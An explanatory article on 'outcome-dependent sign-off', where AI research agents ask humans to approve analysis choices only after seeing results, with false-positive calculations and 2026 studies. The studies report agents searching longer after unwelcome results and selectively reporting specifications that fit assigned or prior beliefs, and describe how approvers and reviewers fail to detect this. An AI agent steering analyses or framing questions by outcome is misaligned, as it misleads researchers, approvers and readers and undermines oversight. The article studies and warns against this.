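# Outcome-dependent sign-off: human approval of analysis choices after an AI agent has seen the results

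## What outcome-dependent sign-off is

Outcome-dependent sign-off occurs when a human approves a choice in a data analysis after the AI agent has seen results that influenced whether it asked for approval, when it asked, or how it worded the options. The approval is recorded as an independent judgement but was only partly independent, even if the human answered carefully and in good faith. The practice is a form of p-hacking. AI research agents have made it easier because they write and run analysis code by themselves and can try several analyses before consulting anyone.

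Suppose a research team tests a tutoring programme on 400 pupils, half of whom receive tutoring, and gives the data to an AI agent. The team's plan has no rule about attendance. The agent compares the two groups' test scores using all 400 pupils and gets p = 0.21, which is not statistically significant by the usual convention. It then excludes pupils with low attendance and gets p = 0.03, which is significant. The agent contacts the lead researcher only after seeing both results. It explains that some pupils were seldom in school, asks whether to exclude them, and recommends doing so, but mentions neither p-value. The researcher finds the argument sensible and agrees. In the paper, the team reports p = 0.03 and writes that the exclusion was the lead researcher's decision.

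That sentence in the paper is accurate, but no reader of the paper can find out that the agent would have reported the first comparison without asking anything if the result had been 0.03.

A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more defensible options exist. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool for mapping the choices in large collections of AI-run analyses, and uses the word similarly, for a set of mutually exclusive options that answer one analytic question. At the attendance fork, keeping everyone measures what the programme does for pupils as schools find them, while dropping the absentees comes closer to measuring what tutoring does for pupils who attend. The default option is the one the agent would use if it asked nobody, which here is keeping all 400. An escalation occurs when the agent puts the decision to a human instead. The human who answers is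 the approver, and the approver's recorded approval of one option is the sign-off. The favourable result is whichever result the agent, the researcher or the task rewards, which in much research is a statistically significant one.

### P-values and the freedom to choose

*The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually assumes that there is no effect. If tutoring did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one in the full sample in about 21 of every 100 such trials. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against misreading this figure as the probability that tutoring does nothing.

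Many fields call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. If a programme has no effect and the analyst fixed the test before seeing any data, 5 per cent of trials will still produce a significant result. The false-positive rate is the share of analyses that report a significant effect when no effect exists. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, a simulation study of researchers who keep adding data until they reach significance, emphasises that this rate differs from the chance that a particular positive finding is false. That chance also depends on how often the effects being tested are real.

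The 5 per cent figure holds only if the data had no part in choosing the test, and analysts have many choices to make. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. They include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which control variables to use. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that researchers treated outlying reaction times differently. Some discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others used a cutoff of 150, 200 or 300, and the cutoffs for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, and Simmons and his colleagues worried that a researcher could therefore justify whichever one happened to give a significant result. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees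 of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, listed 34 researcher degrees of freedom.

P-hacking is choosing among analyses by their results and reporting the chosen one as if it had been fixed beforehand. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, define it more broadly, as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. They distinguish it from HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), in which the researcher changes the hypothesis to suit the data. The tutoring team kept its hypothesis and changed the sample, so its case is p-hacking. Either practice pushes the false-positive rate above 5 per cent. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, freedom to choose between two outcome measures nearly doubled it.

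### Harm without fishing

It is tempting to think that only an analyst who hunts for significance does this kind of damage. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued otherwise. They write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for all the choices that go into it, such as exclusions, transformations and control variables, and they distinguish four procedures:

- *T*(*y*): the analyst runs a single test that leaves nothing to choose.
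- *T*(*y*; φ): the analyst has choices and fixes them before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- *T*(*y*; φ<sub>best</sub>(*y*)): the analyst runs several tests and reports the best. This is fishing.

Gelman and Loken claim that researchers commonly follow *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), take the criticism as an accusation of fishing, and reply that they ran only one analysis. That reply does not answer the criticism, because a p-value refers to hypothetical repetitions of the study and so depends on what the analyst would have done in those repetitions as well. If other data would have led to another reasonable test, with its own chance of reaching significance, the calculation for one fixed test no longer applies. In a 2018 blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman added that he sees little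 difference between choices in preparing the data, such as dropping pupils, and choices in analysing them, such as picking a regression model.

One of the published studies that Gelman and Loken discuss resembles the tutoring case. A team studying men's arm circumference and views on redistribution found that an interaction was not significant among American subjects. The team then removed two items that correlated poorly with the rest of the attitude scale, and the interaction became significant. Gelman and Loken grant that the removal may make perfect sense, but because it depended on the data, they do not think the resulting p-value can be taken at face value.

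The tutoring agent ran both comparisons, so what it did fits the pattern of fishing, with two tests. It could have done similar harm with one. Suppose it had obtained p = 0.21, plotted scores against attendance, noticed that the absentees showed no gain, and written to the researcher before running anything else. It could then have truthfully said that it had tried no alternatives.

An analysis choice can still depend on the data even if a human approves it. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the approver becomes part of φ(*y*). With some data sets, the agent never asks about dropping the absentees, and all 400 pupils stay in the analysis. With others, the agent asks, the researcher says yes, and the absentees are excluded. The published analysis is still a function of the data, and a tutoring programme with no effect has had two chances to look effective.

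### Where the result gets in

The result can determine whether the agent escalates a choice at all. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* attributes the bias of data-driven analysis to researchers changing their exclusion criteria or adding a covariate whenever the first analysis doesn't give the result they hoped for. The tutoring agent likewise asks its question only if the first result is disappointing. The researcher can't easily notice this, because an approver sees the questions the agent asks but not the ones it skipped because the result was pleasing.

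The timing of a question matters even when the decision to ask it does not depend on the data. Suppose an agent asks about attendance in every trial it analyses, whatever the first result. If it waits until it has seen both p-values, it can try attendance cutoffs of 80, 85 and then 90 per cent, and raise the subject once one of them works. The same question would be harmless if the agent asked it before the first comparison.

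The agent also decides how to word the options, which cutoffs to list, what reasons to give for them, and what to recommend. It can describe the same option as excluding pupils who were hardly exposed to the programme or as removing pupils whom the team had randomly assigned. An experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, shows how reasons can follow results. They gave AI agents the same survey data and opposing beliefs about whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. Two agents got essentially the same negative estimate. The one with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to confounding between countries and planned a further adjustment. Confounding between countries is a legitimate concern, so an approver who saw only that argument would have had no reason to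 object to it, and no way of telling that the agent might not have raised it if the estimate had been positive.

The record becomes misleading when the team cites the researcher's answer to a biased question as the justification for the choice. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decision" for a choice that is present in an analyst's code but absent from the written report. The paper discloses the attendance exclusion and attributes it to a person, so it is not a silent decision, and a reader looking for undisclosed choices will pass over it. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, describes a related effect called "confidence laundering", in which the polished format of AI output makes weak evidence seem more authoritative than it is. In the tutoring case, the authority comes from the researcher's name, and the researcher takes on much of the responsibility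 despite having only answered the question as the agent put it.

### Who knows the result

The tutoring case has variants that look alike in the finished paper and differ a good deal in what the sign-off is worth.

| Who has seen the results | What happens in the tutoring case | What the sign-off supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only | The researcher receives the attendance question without the p-values | An opinion on attendance; the reported p-value is unreliable |
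| The agent and the approver | The researcher sees 0.21 and 0.03, then chooses | An exploratory finding, provided the paper gives both results and the order of events |
| Neither | The agent asks before it compares any scores | An ordinary test, as far as this fork is concerned |

The agent-only variant is the most deceptive because an approver who has not seen the results resembles a blind reviewer. Not seeing them does keep the approver's own wishes from biasing the decision, but the agent's choice of what to ask can still depend on the results. For example, a researcher might believe, with good arguments, that trials of this kind should always drop pupils with low attendance. If the agent consults her only after disappointing results, those pupils are dropped only in trials where dropping them might rescue the finding. The set of published results is then biased, even though she applied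 the same rule every time she was asked.

Showing the approver both p-values ends the concealment, but it can bias her choice. Simmons and colleagues cite a large psychological literature on how readily people justify the conclusion they want, and they expect researchers facing an ambiguous choice to decide, sincerely, on the option that gives significance. An approver who has seen both results can at least tell readers what happened.

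When neither the agent nor the human has seen the results, neither the agent's question nor the human's answer can depend on them. *ForkSCOPE* blinds only the human. Its viewer lets a reviewer inspect forks and see where analyses diverge without learning how any single option would change the outcome, so the reviewer judges whether the options are properly formed, not which of them gives a preferred answer. The analyses under review have already been run, so the tool does not blind the analysing agent. The reverse can also happen. If a researcher has looked at interim scores that the agent has not seen, her answer may depend on the results even though the agent's question does not.

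### Ordinary consultation

An agent can still reasonably ask a person to make analysis choices. Balaji and colleagues built their system to refer choices to a person when it cannot resolve them from the evidence. If the tutoring agent had asked about attendance before comparing any scores, the researcher's answer would have been an ordinary methodological decision, and either option would have left the false-positive rate at 5 per cent.

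A question asked after the result can also be legitimate, since researchers do find unforeseen problems in their data, sometimes because a result looked odd. The agent should then tell the approver everything it has computed, and the team should tell its readers the same. According to Wasserstein and Lazar, a choice of what to present that rests on statistical results severely compromises the interpretation of those results unless the reader learns of "the choice and its basis". Readers who are told only who made the choice still don't know which results prompted it or what the alternatives were. Simmons and colleagues ask more concretely that authors who eliminate observations also report the results with those observations included. In the tutoring paper, a sentence or two could explain that the plan had no attendance rule, that the comparison of all 400 pupils gave p = 0.21, that the agent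 then tried an exclusion, which gave p = 0.03, and recommended it, and that the lead researcher accepted the exclusion afterwards.

Disclosure of this kind doesn't give a p-value of 0.03 the meaning it would have had under a fixed plan. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for researchers who say that their analysis would have been different with different data, and that a paper should report what its authors found, but they point out that these researchers have given up the p-value argument. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* similarly argues that flexible analyses are fine if authors report them as exploratory, especially as the basis for a replication with analyses specified in advance, but that they cannot support strong conclusions.

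### A description, not an accusation

The name "outcome-dependent sign-off" describes a relation between a result and an approval, without implying a motive. Gelman and Loken came to regret the spread of the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they suggest a conscious search, and researchers who know they made no such search conclude that the problem doesn't affect them. Gelman repeated the warning in *people are missing the point on wansink* (2018), where he feared that a focus on misdeeds would lead critics to accuse honest scientists unfairly and would reassure careless ones who weren't cheating. An accusing name for an agent's request for approval after it has seen the results would invite the same two errors. For example, a supervisor might look for lies in the agent's messages, find none, and approve the study.

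Outcome-dependent sign-off can happen without anyone being dishonest. An agent that checks its work harder after disappointing results than after pleasing ones will find more reasons to escalate the disappointing ones, and those reasons may all be good. Ashton gives a composite example of a human analyst working with an AI assistant on whether a new authorisation rule reduced unnecessary medical imaging. The first estimate is a 3 per cent reduction, which is not significant. The estimate rises to 5 per cent (p = 0.08) with controls for age and sex, then to 7 per cent (p = 0.03) without emergency imaging, and then to 9 per cent (p = 0.01) with only continuously enrolled members. The analyst believes each step is a legitimate refinement, and each could be on its own. If a manager also approved the last two exclusions by e-mail, that would be outcome-dependent sign-off.

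Miao and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents, like people, can let results drive their choice of analysis without being encouraged to. The researchers told each agent to use its best statistical judgement and didn't tell any of them to p-hack or reach a particular result, yet the agents' final reports leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. The agents chose their final analyses without consulting a human, so the experiment is direct evidence of result-driven choice but only indirect evidence of result-driven escalation.

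## How much a late question raises the false-positive rate

Elementary probability is enough to calculate how many extra false positives arise when an agent asks its question only after a disappointing result. Suppose that a treatment has no effect and that the team calls a result significant when p is below 0.05. Option A is the default analysis and option B is the alternative, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving a significant result. Assume for now that the two results are independent, as they would be if each came from its own sample. Let *a* be the probability that the approver chooses B when asked.

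If the agent always asks before it computes anything, the team reports A with probability 1 − *a* and B with probability *a*, so the false-positive rate is

(1 − *a*) × 0.05 + *a* × 0.05 = 0.05.

The approver's preference does not affect the false-positive rate, which stays at 5 per cent whether she always chooses B, never chooses it or tosses a coin.

Now let the agent run A first. If A is significant, the agent reports it without consulting anyone, and if A fails, the agent asks. A false positive can arise in two ways. Either A is significant by chance (probability 0.05), or A fails (0.95), the approver chooses B (*a*) and B is significant by chance (0.05). The total is

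0.05 + 0.95 × *a* × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.0475*a*.

The false-positive rate is 7.4 per cent if the approver chooses B half the time and 9.75 per cent if she always does. In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) study the case without an approver, where a researcher reports the preferred analysis if it reaches the target and tries others if it doesn't. They call this the threshold approach.

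### Why an impartial approver does not repair the error

The false-positive rate is 0.05 + 0.0475*a* even if the approver is a careful methodologist who has seen no p-values and has no preferred result. The rate exceeds 5 per cent because the team keeps A whenever its result is favourable and sometimes switches to B when it isn't. Better judgement by the approver doesn't help, since it only changes *a*. The rate is highest when she approves every request, even if she is right about B's merits, and it returns to 5 per cent only if she refuses every one.

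Real agents may be less strict about when they ask. Let *s*<sub>fail</sub> be the probability that the team ends up with B after A has failed, and *s*<sub>sig</sub> the same probability after A has come out significant. If the agent has not yet looked at B, the rate becomes

0.05 + 0.0475 × (*s*<sub>fail</sub> − *s*<sub>sig</sub>).

Suppose the agent asks after 80 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of successes, and the approver accepts B half the time. The probability of choosing B is then 0.4 after a failure and 0.1 after a success, and the false-positive rate is 6.4 per cent. The agent's wording can also raise the rate, even if the agent asks every time. If the wording leads the approver to choose B after 70 per cent of failures and 30 per cent of successes, the rate is 6.9 per cent. The rate stays at 5 per cent only when the approver is equally likely to choose B after a failure and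 after a success.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) state in *Inference After Coding Agents* that a p-value needs no correction if the analysis is selected independently of its p-value. Their model leaves out human feedback on interim results, but this general condition explains why blinding the approver to the results isn't enough. The agent has seen the results when it decides whether to ask for approval, and the team's final selection also depends on that decision.

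### When the agent has also seen the alternative

An agent may also run B before deciding whether to ask. If it asks only when A has failed and B has succeeded, the overall false-positive rate is again 0.05 + 0.0475*a*, but every approved switch now produces a false positive. The table covers 1,000 trials of treatments that have no effect, with an approver who chooses B half the time.

| When the agent asks | Questions | Switches to B | Significant switches | Significant results in total |
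|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 1,000 | 500 | 25 | 50 |
| Only after A fails | 950 | 475 | 24 | 74 |
| Only after A fails and B succeeds | 48 | 24 | 24 | 74 |

If an agent asks to switch after every failure of A, without looking at B, 5 per cent of the approved switches give significant results, as they should. The excess false positives are among the trials that stayed with A, where 50 of 525 results (9.5 per cent) are significant, so an auditor who examined only the approved switches would miss them.

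If the agent has looked at B and asks to switch only when B's result is significant, every approved switch will be significant, whether or not the treatments work. Once a reader knows that a switch was made under this rule, its significance therefore adds no evidence of an effect, though the size of the p-value still can. When there is no effect, B's p-values among these switches are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 60 per cent of them are 0.03 or lower, which makes a p-value of 0.03 unremarkable. Only 0.2 per cent are 0.0001 or lower.

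### Several alternatives

Most forks offer more than two options, and most analyses have more than one fork. Suppose the agent tries *k* independent alternatives after A fails and recommends one that is significant, if there is one. The probability that none of them is significant is 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, so the false-positive rate is

0.05 + *a* × 0.95 × (1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>) = 0.05 + *a*(0.95 − 0.95<sup>*k*+1</sup>).

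| Alternatives tried | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 8.8% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 15.8% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 24.1% | 35.5% | 43.1% |

With ten alternatives, the team's false-positive rate is still about 35 per cent when the approver rejects one recommendation in five. The rate rises because the agent knows the alternatives' results. If the agent had suggested one of the ten without running any, the rate would fall back to 0.05 + 0.0475*a*.

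An AI agent can run many more than ten analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 complete analyses of three datasets by autonomous agents, about two-thirds of which passed the study's automated validity check.

A stricter threshold can compensate for a known number of attempts, but McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, point out that researchers will respond to it by trying more analyses. They calculate that a two-sided test needs a cutoff of 2.57 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, to keep the false-positive rate at 5 per cent once researchers have adjusted. They based that figure on evidence about how often human researchers complete studies in the social and medical sciences. An agent that can finish many more attempts before its deadline would require an even higher cutoff.

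### Analyses of the same data

At most forks, the two analyses are not independent. When an agent drops some participants, everyone in the smaller sample was also in the larger one. If the two groups look alike in the full sample, they will probably look alike in the subset too. When chance produces a significant difference in the subset, it has often already produced one in the full sample, so the agent had no reason to ask. Both effects reduce the number of trials in which A fails and B succeeds, and only those trials add false positives.

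Suppose B keeps a fraction *f* of the participants, drawn equally from both groups, and scores vary equally among those kept and those dropped. The test statistic for the full sample is then √*f* times the statistic for those kept plus √(1 − *f*) times the statistic for those dropped, so its correlation with B's statistic is √*f*. In the tutoring example, dropping 80 of the 400 pupils would give a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89.

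The rates below come from numerically integrating the joint normal distribution of the two statistics with Simpson's rule, using two-sided tests with a cutoff of 1.96. The probability that A is not significant and B is significant is 2.1 per cent when B drops a fifth of the sample, compared with 4.75 per cent if the two statistics were independent. The false-positive rate is 0.05 plus *a* times this probability.

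| Alternative B | Correlation with A | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 10% of the sample | 0.95 | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Drops 20% of the sample | 0.89 | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Drops 50% of the sample | 0.71 | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Uses an independent sample | 0 | 7.4% | 9.75% |

A single question about a modest exclusion thus adds one or two percentage points to the false-positive rate. The √*f* rule may understate the increase when the reason for exclusion predicts the outcome, as attendance probably predicts test scores. Chance differences in attendance between the groups then add noise to the full comparison that the restricted one lacks, which lowers the correlation between the two. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a drug in a whole population and in parts of it. *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations* uses subgroup sizes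 to estimate the correlations and set the cutoffs. *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses based on a continuous biomarker* reports that standard cutoffs for nested samples can fail if the analysis doesn't adjust for traits that predict the outcome, although the failure is substantial only when those traits are strong predictors.

Other analysis choices raise the false-positive rate by different amounts. Elliott and colleagues find that switching between two control variables hardly raises the rate when the resulting tests are nearly identical, and almost doubles it when the tests are weakly correlated. In their example with instrumental variables, a researcher who can use two instruments together or either one alone has a false-positive rate of 11 per cent. Changing how a time-series standard error accounts for correlation over time has only a modest effect,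 because the two test statistics are almost the same.

Each additional analysis choice adds less to the false-positive rate when the results are correlated, but many choices together can still raise it substantially. In *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, Ulrich and Miller (2020) calculate a false-positive rate of 34 per cent for a researcher who can choose among ten outcome measures correlated at 0.2, compared with 40 per cent if the measures were independent.

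### The benchmark simulations

The best-known figures for this flexibility come from Simmons and colleagues, who simulated small experiments with no true effect and 20 observations in each group. For each kind of flexibility, they generated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05.

| What the researcher may vary | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
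| Adding 10 observations per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measures and added observations | 14.4% |
| Outcome measures, added observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The 7.7 per cent figure for added observations agrees with the integration above. The first 20 observations make up two-thirds of the final 30, so the two tests have a correlation of about 0.82, and the figure falls between the rates for dropping a fifth and dropping half of a sample.

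These simulations have no approver, which is equivalent to having one who accepts every recommendation. A partly sceptical approver would lower the false-positive rate but still leave it high. If the team falls back on a default test with a 5 per cent rate whenever the approver refuses, accepting half of the recommendations would reduce the rate from 60.7 per cent to about 33 per cent, and accepting four in five would reduce it to about 50 per cent.

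Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show that flexible analysis can support an impossible claim. Students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by birth date, nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). The result depended on controlling for the age of each student's father, and without that control p was 0.33. The stated reason for the control, that father's age accounts for differences in baseline age, would have sounded sensible to an approver who knew neither p-value. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance, and that everyone had considered this a minor offence, like jaywalking. The three changed their minds when they saw the simulation results.

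A large sample offers little protection against false positives. Stefan and Schönbrodt varied group sizes from 30 to 300 and found that testing the whole sample and then each half of a random split gave a false-positive rate slightly above 10 per cent at every size. For outlier exclusion, the rate rose to almost 30 per cent when the simulated researcher tried 12 detection methods. Switching among versions of the standard test for comparing two groups produced a rate of only about 7.5 per cent. A supervisor therefore can't judge an agent's late question by the number of options alone, because the risk also depends on how much the options change the data.

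### Exaggerated effect sizes

Late questions also make effects look larger than they are. Suppose a programme truly raises scores by 1 point and each analysis estimates this with a standard error of 1 point. An estimate must exceed 1.96 points to be significantly positive, so every significant positive estimate is at least 1.96 times the true effect. These estimates average about 2.5 points.

The same is true of any study that readers notice only because it is significant. If a team fixes its analysis and reports every result, however, the high and low estimates balance and the average is the true effect of 1 point. A late question removes this balance. Suppose the agent asks only when A's estimate is below 1.96 and an independent B's is above it, and the approver always agrees. The team then replaces low estimates with high ones and never the reverse, so its average over all trials rises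 to 1.25 points, even if it publishes every trial. For a true effect of 2.8 points, which a single analysis would detect about 80 per cent of the time, the average overstatement is 10 per cent.

Elliott and colleagues derive similar biases for correlated analyses. In their threshold approach, the bias is largest when the true effect is small, because the preferred analysis then fails most often and the researcher turns to another. By their formula, a researcher who always takes the better of two equally precise estimates with correlation *ρ* overstates the effect by an average of √((1 − *ρ*)/π) standard errors, which is 0.56 for independent estimates and 0.40 for a correlation of 0.5.

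### Does the extra power make up for it?

A second chance also helps real effects reach significance. Ulrich and Miller argue that this gain in power offsets much of the harm that p-hacking does to replication, and that findings fail to replicate mainly because true effects are rare in some fields.

Their argument is stronger when the agent tries few alternatives. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and each analysis has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. When questions are asked in advance, 47 per cent of significant findings are false. With a late question about one independent alternative and an approver who always agrees, the false-positive rate nearly doubles, but power also rises from 50 to 75 per cent, so the share of significant findings that are false rises only to 54 per cent. With ten alternatives, power is close to its limit of 100 per cent but the false-positive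 rate has kept rising, so about 80 per cent of significant findings are false.

### If the alternative is the better analysis

A researcher may object that B should be used whenever it is better justified, regardless of when the question came up. This can be right for estimation. If A includes records from a broken instrument, B will probably give the better estimate, and Simmons and colleagues accept that a correct interpretation may require some exclusions.

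The p-value, however, depends on what the team would have done with other data. If B is the better analysis, it was also better in the 50 of every 1,000 null trials where A was significant and the agent asked nothing. A team that used B in all 1,000 trials would have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but one that uses B only when A is not significant has a rate of 9.75 per cent if the two analyses are independent, even if its reasons for choosing B are just as good. Under that second procedure, the team would report a p-value of 0.03 or lower in 5.85 per cent of null trials: 3 per cent from A, and 2.85 per cent from B after A has failed.

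The objection holds in one narrow case, where B uses fresh data and the agent asks before looking at them. B's p-value is then correct for B alone, but the team's overall false-positive rate is still too high because the team would have reported A had A succeeded. When A and B use the same data, even B's own p-value is wrong. If B drops a fifth of the sample and the agent asks after A fails, without having run B, only 2.2 per cent of switches to B are significant when there is no real effect, so the nominal p-value is too large. If the agent has run B and asks only because B succeeded, every switch is significant.

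## What AI agents do once they have seen the results

A late question raises the false-positive rate only if the agent behaves differently after a favourable result than after an unfavourable one. In 2026, several research groups measured something close to this difference. They had AI agents analyse data, logged the analyses, and checked whether the results affected what the agents did next and what they reported. The agents made every analysis choice themselves, without asking a human.

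### Searching on after an unwelcome result

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave AI agents the same numbers under different labels. The agents received synthetic records of 20,000 patients and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol use or "exposure X", depending on the session. Before the experiment, all four agents had rated alcohol as the most likely cause of this cancer and vaccination as the least likely. The instructions did not favour any conclusion. The main experiment had 1,800 sessions, including similar tasks on election fraud and military forecasting.

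In the medical data, the exposure did raise the risk of cancer, but the estimated effect depended on which variables the agent adjusted for. An agent that adjusted only for patients' characteristics before the exposure would find that it nearly doubled the odds of cancer. The agent could also adjust for clinic visits and medication recorded during follow-up. This shrank the estimate, because those variables come after the exposure and can absorb part of its effect.

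GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, concluded that the exposure caused cancer in all of its alcohol sessions but in only 12 per cent of its vaccination sessions. The gap between alcohol and vaccination sessions was 84 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 70 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The conclusions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hardly depended on the label.

A gap of this kind does not prove that results drove the analysis. An analyst who has good reason to doubt that vaccines cause throat cancer may sensibly ask for stronger evidence before accepting it. Yang therefore looked for two further signs in the logs:

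- **Asymmetric search:** the agent works longer when an intermediate result conflicts with its prior belief than when the result fits.
- **Asymmetric updating:** the agent uses the same data differently depending on whether the result is favourable, for instance by treating an analysis as correct only when it gives the expected answer.

Another 600 sessions used medical data with the pattern reversed. The exposure had no effect, and adjusting for the baseline variables correctly showed none, but adjusting for the follow-up variables made the exposure look harmful. The baseline result fitted the agents' beliefs about vaccination but conflicted with their beliefs about alcohol.

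The table shows what the agents did after they first ran the baseline analysis. In each pair, the left figure is for sessions where the baseline result fitted the agent's belief, and the right figure is for sessions where it conflicted with that belief.

| Data | Agent | Commands run afterwards | Last analysis used follow-up variables | Reported analysis used them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 / 4.48 | 26% / 52% | 6% / 66% |
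| Real harm | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 / 19.24 | 4% / 10% | 0% / 8% |
| Real harm | GLM-5.2 | 1.92 / 4.18 | 4% / 52% | 40% / 72% |
| Real harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 / 5.18 | 8% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| No effect | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.52 / 1.65 | 4% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| No effect | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.24 / 17.56 | 6% / 20% | 0% / 12% |
| No effect | GLM-5.2 | 3.22 / 3.67 | 4% / 22% | 0% / 20% |
| No effect | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.14 / 4.80 | 12% / 2% | 0% / 0% |

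The evidence for asymmetric search is mixed. When the harm was real, Claude Opus 4.8 ran four times as many commands after an unwelcome result as after a welcome one. But when there was no effect, the difference was about one extra command in eight sessions, which could be noise.

The evidence for asymmetric updating is stronger, especially when comparing sessions with the same label. When the exposure was vaccination, Claude Opus 4.8 reported an analysis with follow-up variables in 66 per cent of sessions where those variables weakened an apparent harm, and in none where they created one. For GLM-5.2 the figures were 72 per cent and zero. A belief that the analysis should account for vaccinated people seeing doctors more often would not explain the difference, because it would apply equally to both sets of data. The agents could have been responding to some other pattern that differed between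 the two sets, but the timing of the follow-up variables, which makes them unsuitable, was the same in both. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, and clearer in the medical task than in the other two.

In the vaccination sessions, the favourable result was no effect. A supervisor who watches only for agents that chase significance would miss an agent that keeps reanalysing the data until a significant harm disappears. If such an agent could consult someone, it might ask whether to adjust for clinic visits in a vaccine study but never ask in an alcohol study. The question would seem conscientious, and an approver who saw only the vaccine study could not tell that the agent was asking it selectively.

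GPT-5.6 Sol often applied the same analytical rule whether or not the intermediate results supported its beliefs, but its conclusions were not always correct. When the data contained no effect, it wrongly concluded that the exposure caused cancer in 26 per cent of vaccination sessions, 40 per cent of "exposure X" sessions and 32 per cent of alcohol sessions.

### Exploration and selection over 100 analyses

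Yang relied on the models' existing beliefs. Miao and colleagues instead assigned each agent a belief, or persona, in a short paragraph of its instructions and followed the agent through a long series of analyses. The four questions were about the effects of immigration on welfare attitudes, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria on body weight. Each question had two opposing personas with 20 agents per persona, for a total of 160 agents.

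Each agent worked through ten rounds, designing and running ten specifications in each. A specification is one complete set of choices about variables, sample and statistical model. The agent could see all its earlier results when it planned the next round. After the tenth round, it picked one of its 100 specifications to report as its finding. A whole run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

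In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical estimates on all four questions. The gap widened by the tenth round, and widened further when the agents chose what to report. Miao and colleagues call the first increase exploration and the second selection. Both contributed substantially to the final gap on every question.

The agents had their beliefs from the start but saw no results until after the first round. Their beliefs alone seem to have had little influence on which analyses they tried first, and their estimates diverged once they could see which analyses gave which answers. This is not conclusive evidence that seeing the results caused the divergence, because no agents went through ten rounds without seeing them. Agents may also have used up the ordinary specifications and turned to less ordinary ones, which left more room for their beliefs to matter.

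The immigration question shows how exploration can favour one side without any visibly bad choice. An analyst can measure immigration by the stock of immigrants living in a country or by the flow of new arrivals. In these data, stock measures tended to give negative estimates of immigration's effect on welfare support, and flow measures positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for agents with the pro-immigration persona as for those with the anti-immigration persona. In general, the more positive the results an analytic option tended to give, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it (a rank correlation of 0.72).

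In their final reports, the two groups of agents accordingly gave different estimates of how support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points between human research teams with opposing views on immigration who had analysed the same data. The gap in statistical significance, measured by the test statistic, was much larger for the agents (5.7) than for the human teams (0.6). Researchers usually hope for a significant result, so this gap may matter more for false positives than the gap in estimates.

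Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions. Their estimates differed by 0.8 points, two-fifths of the gap between their estimates from the real data.

An AI reviewer built on a different company's model found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 per cent). People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40, with three reviewers per report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the reports (78 per cent). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas, so reviewing the reports did not remove the bias.

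These pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they appear. The reviewers judged a structured summary of the chosen specification that left out the other 99. The human reviewers agreed only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing every report.

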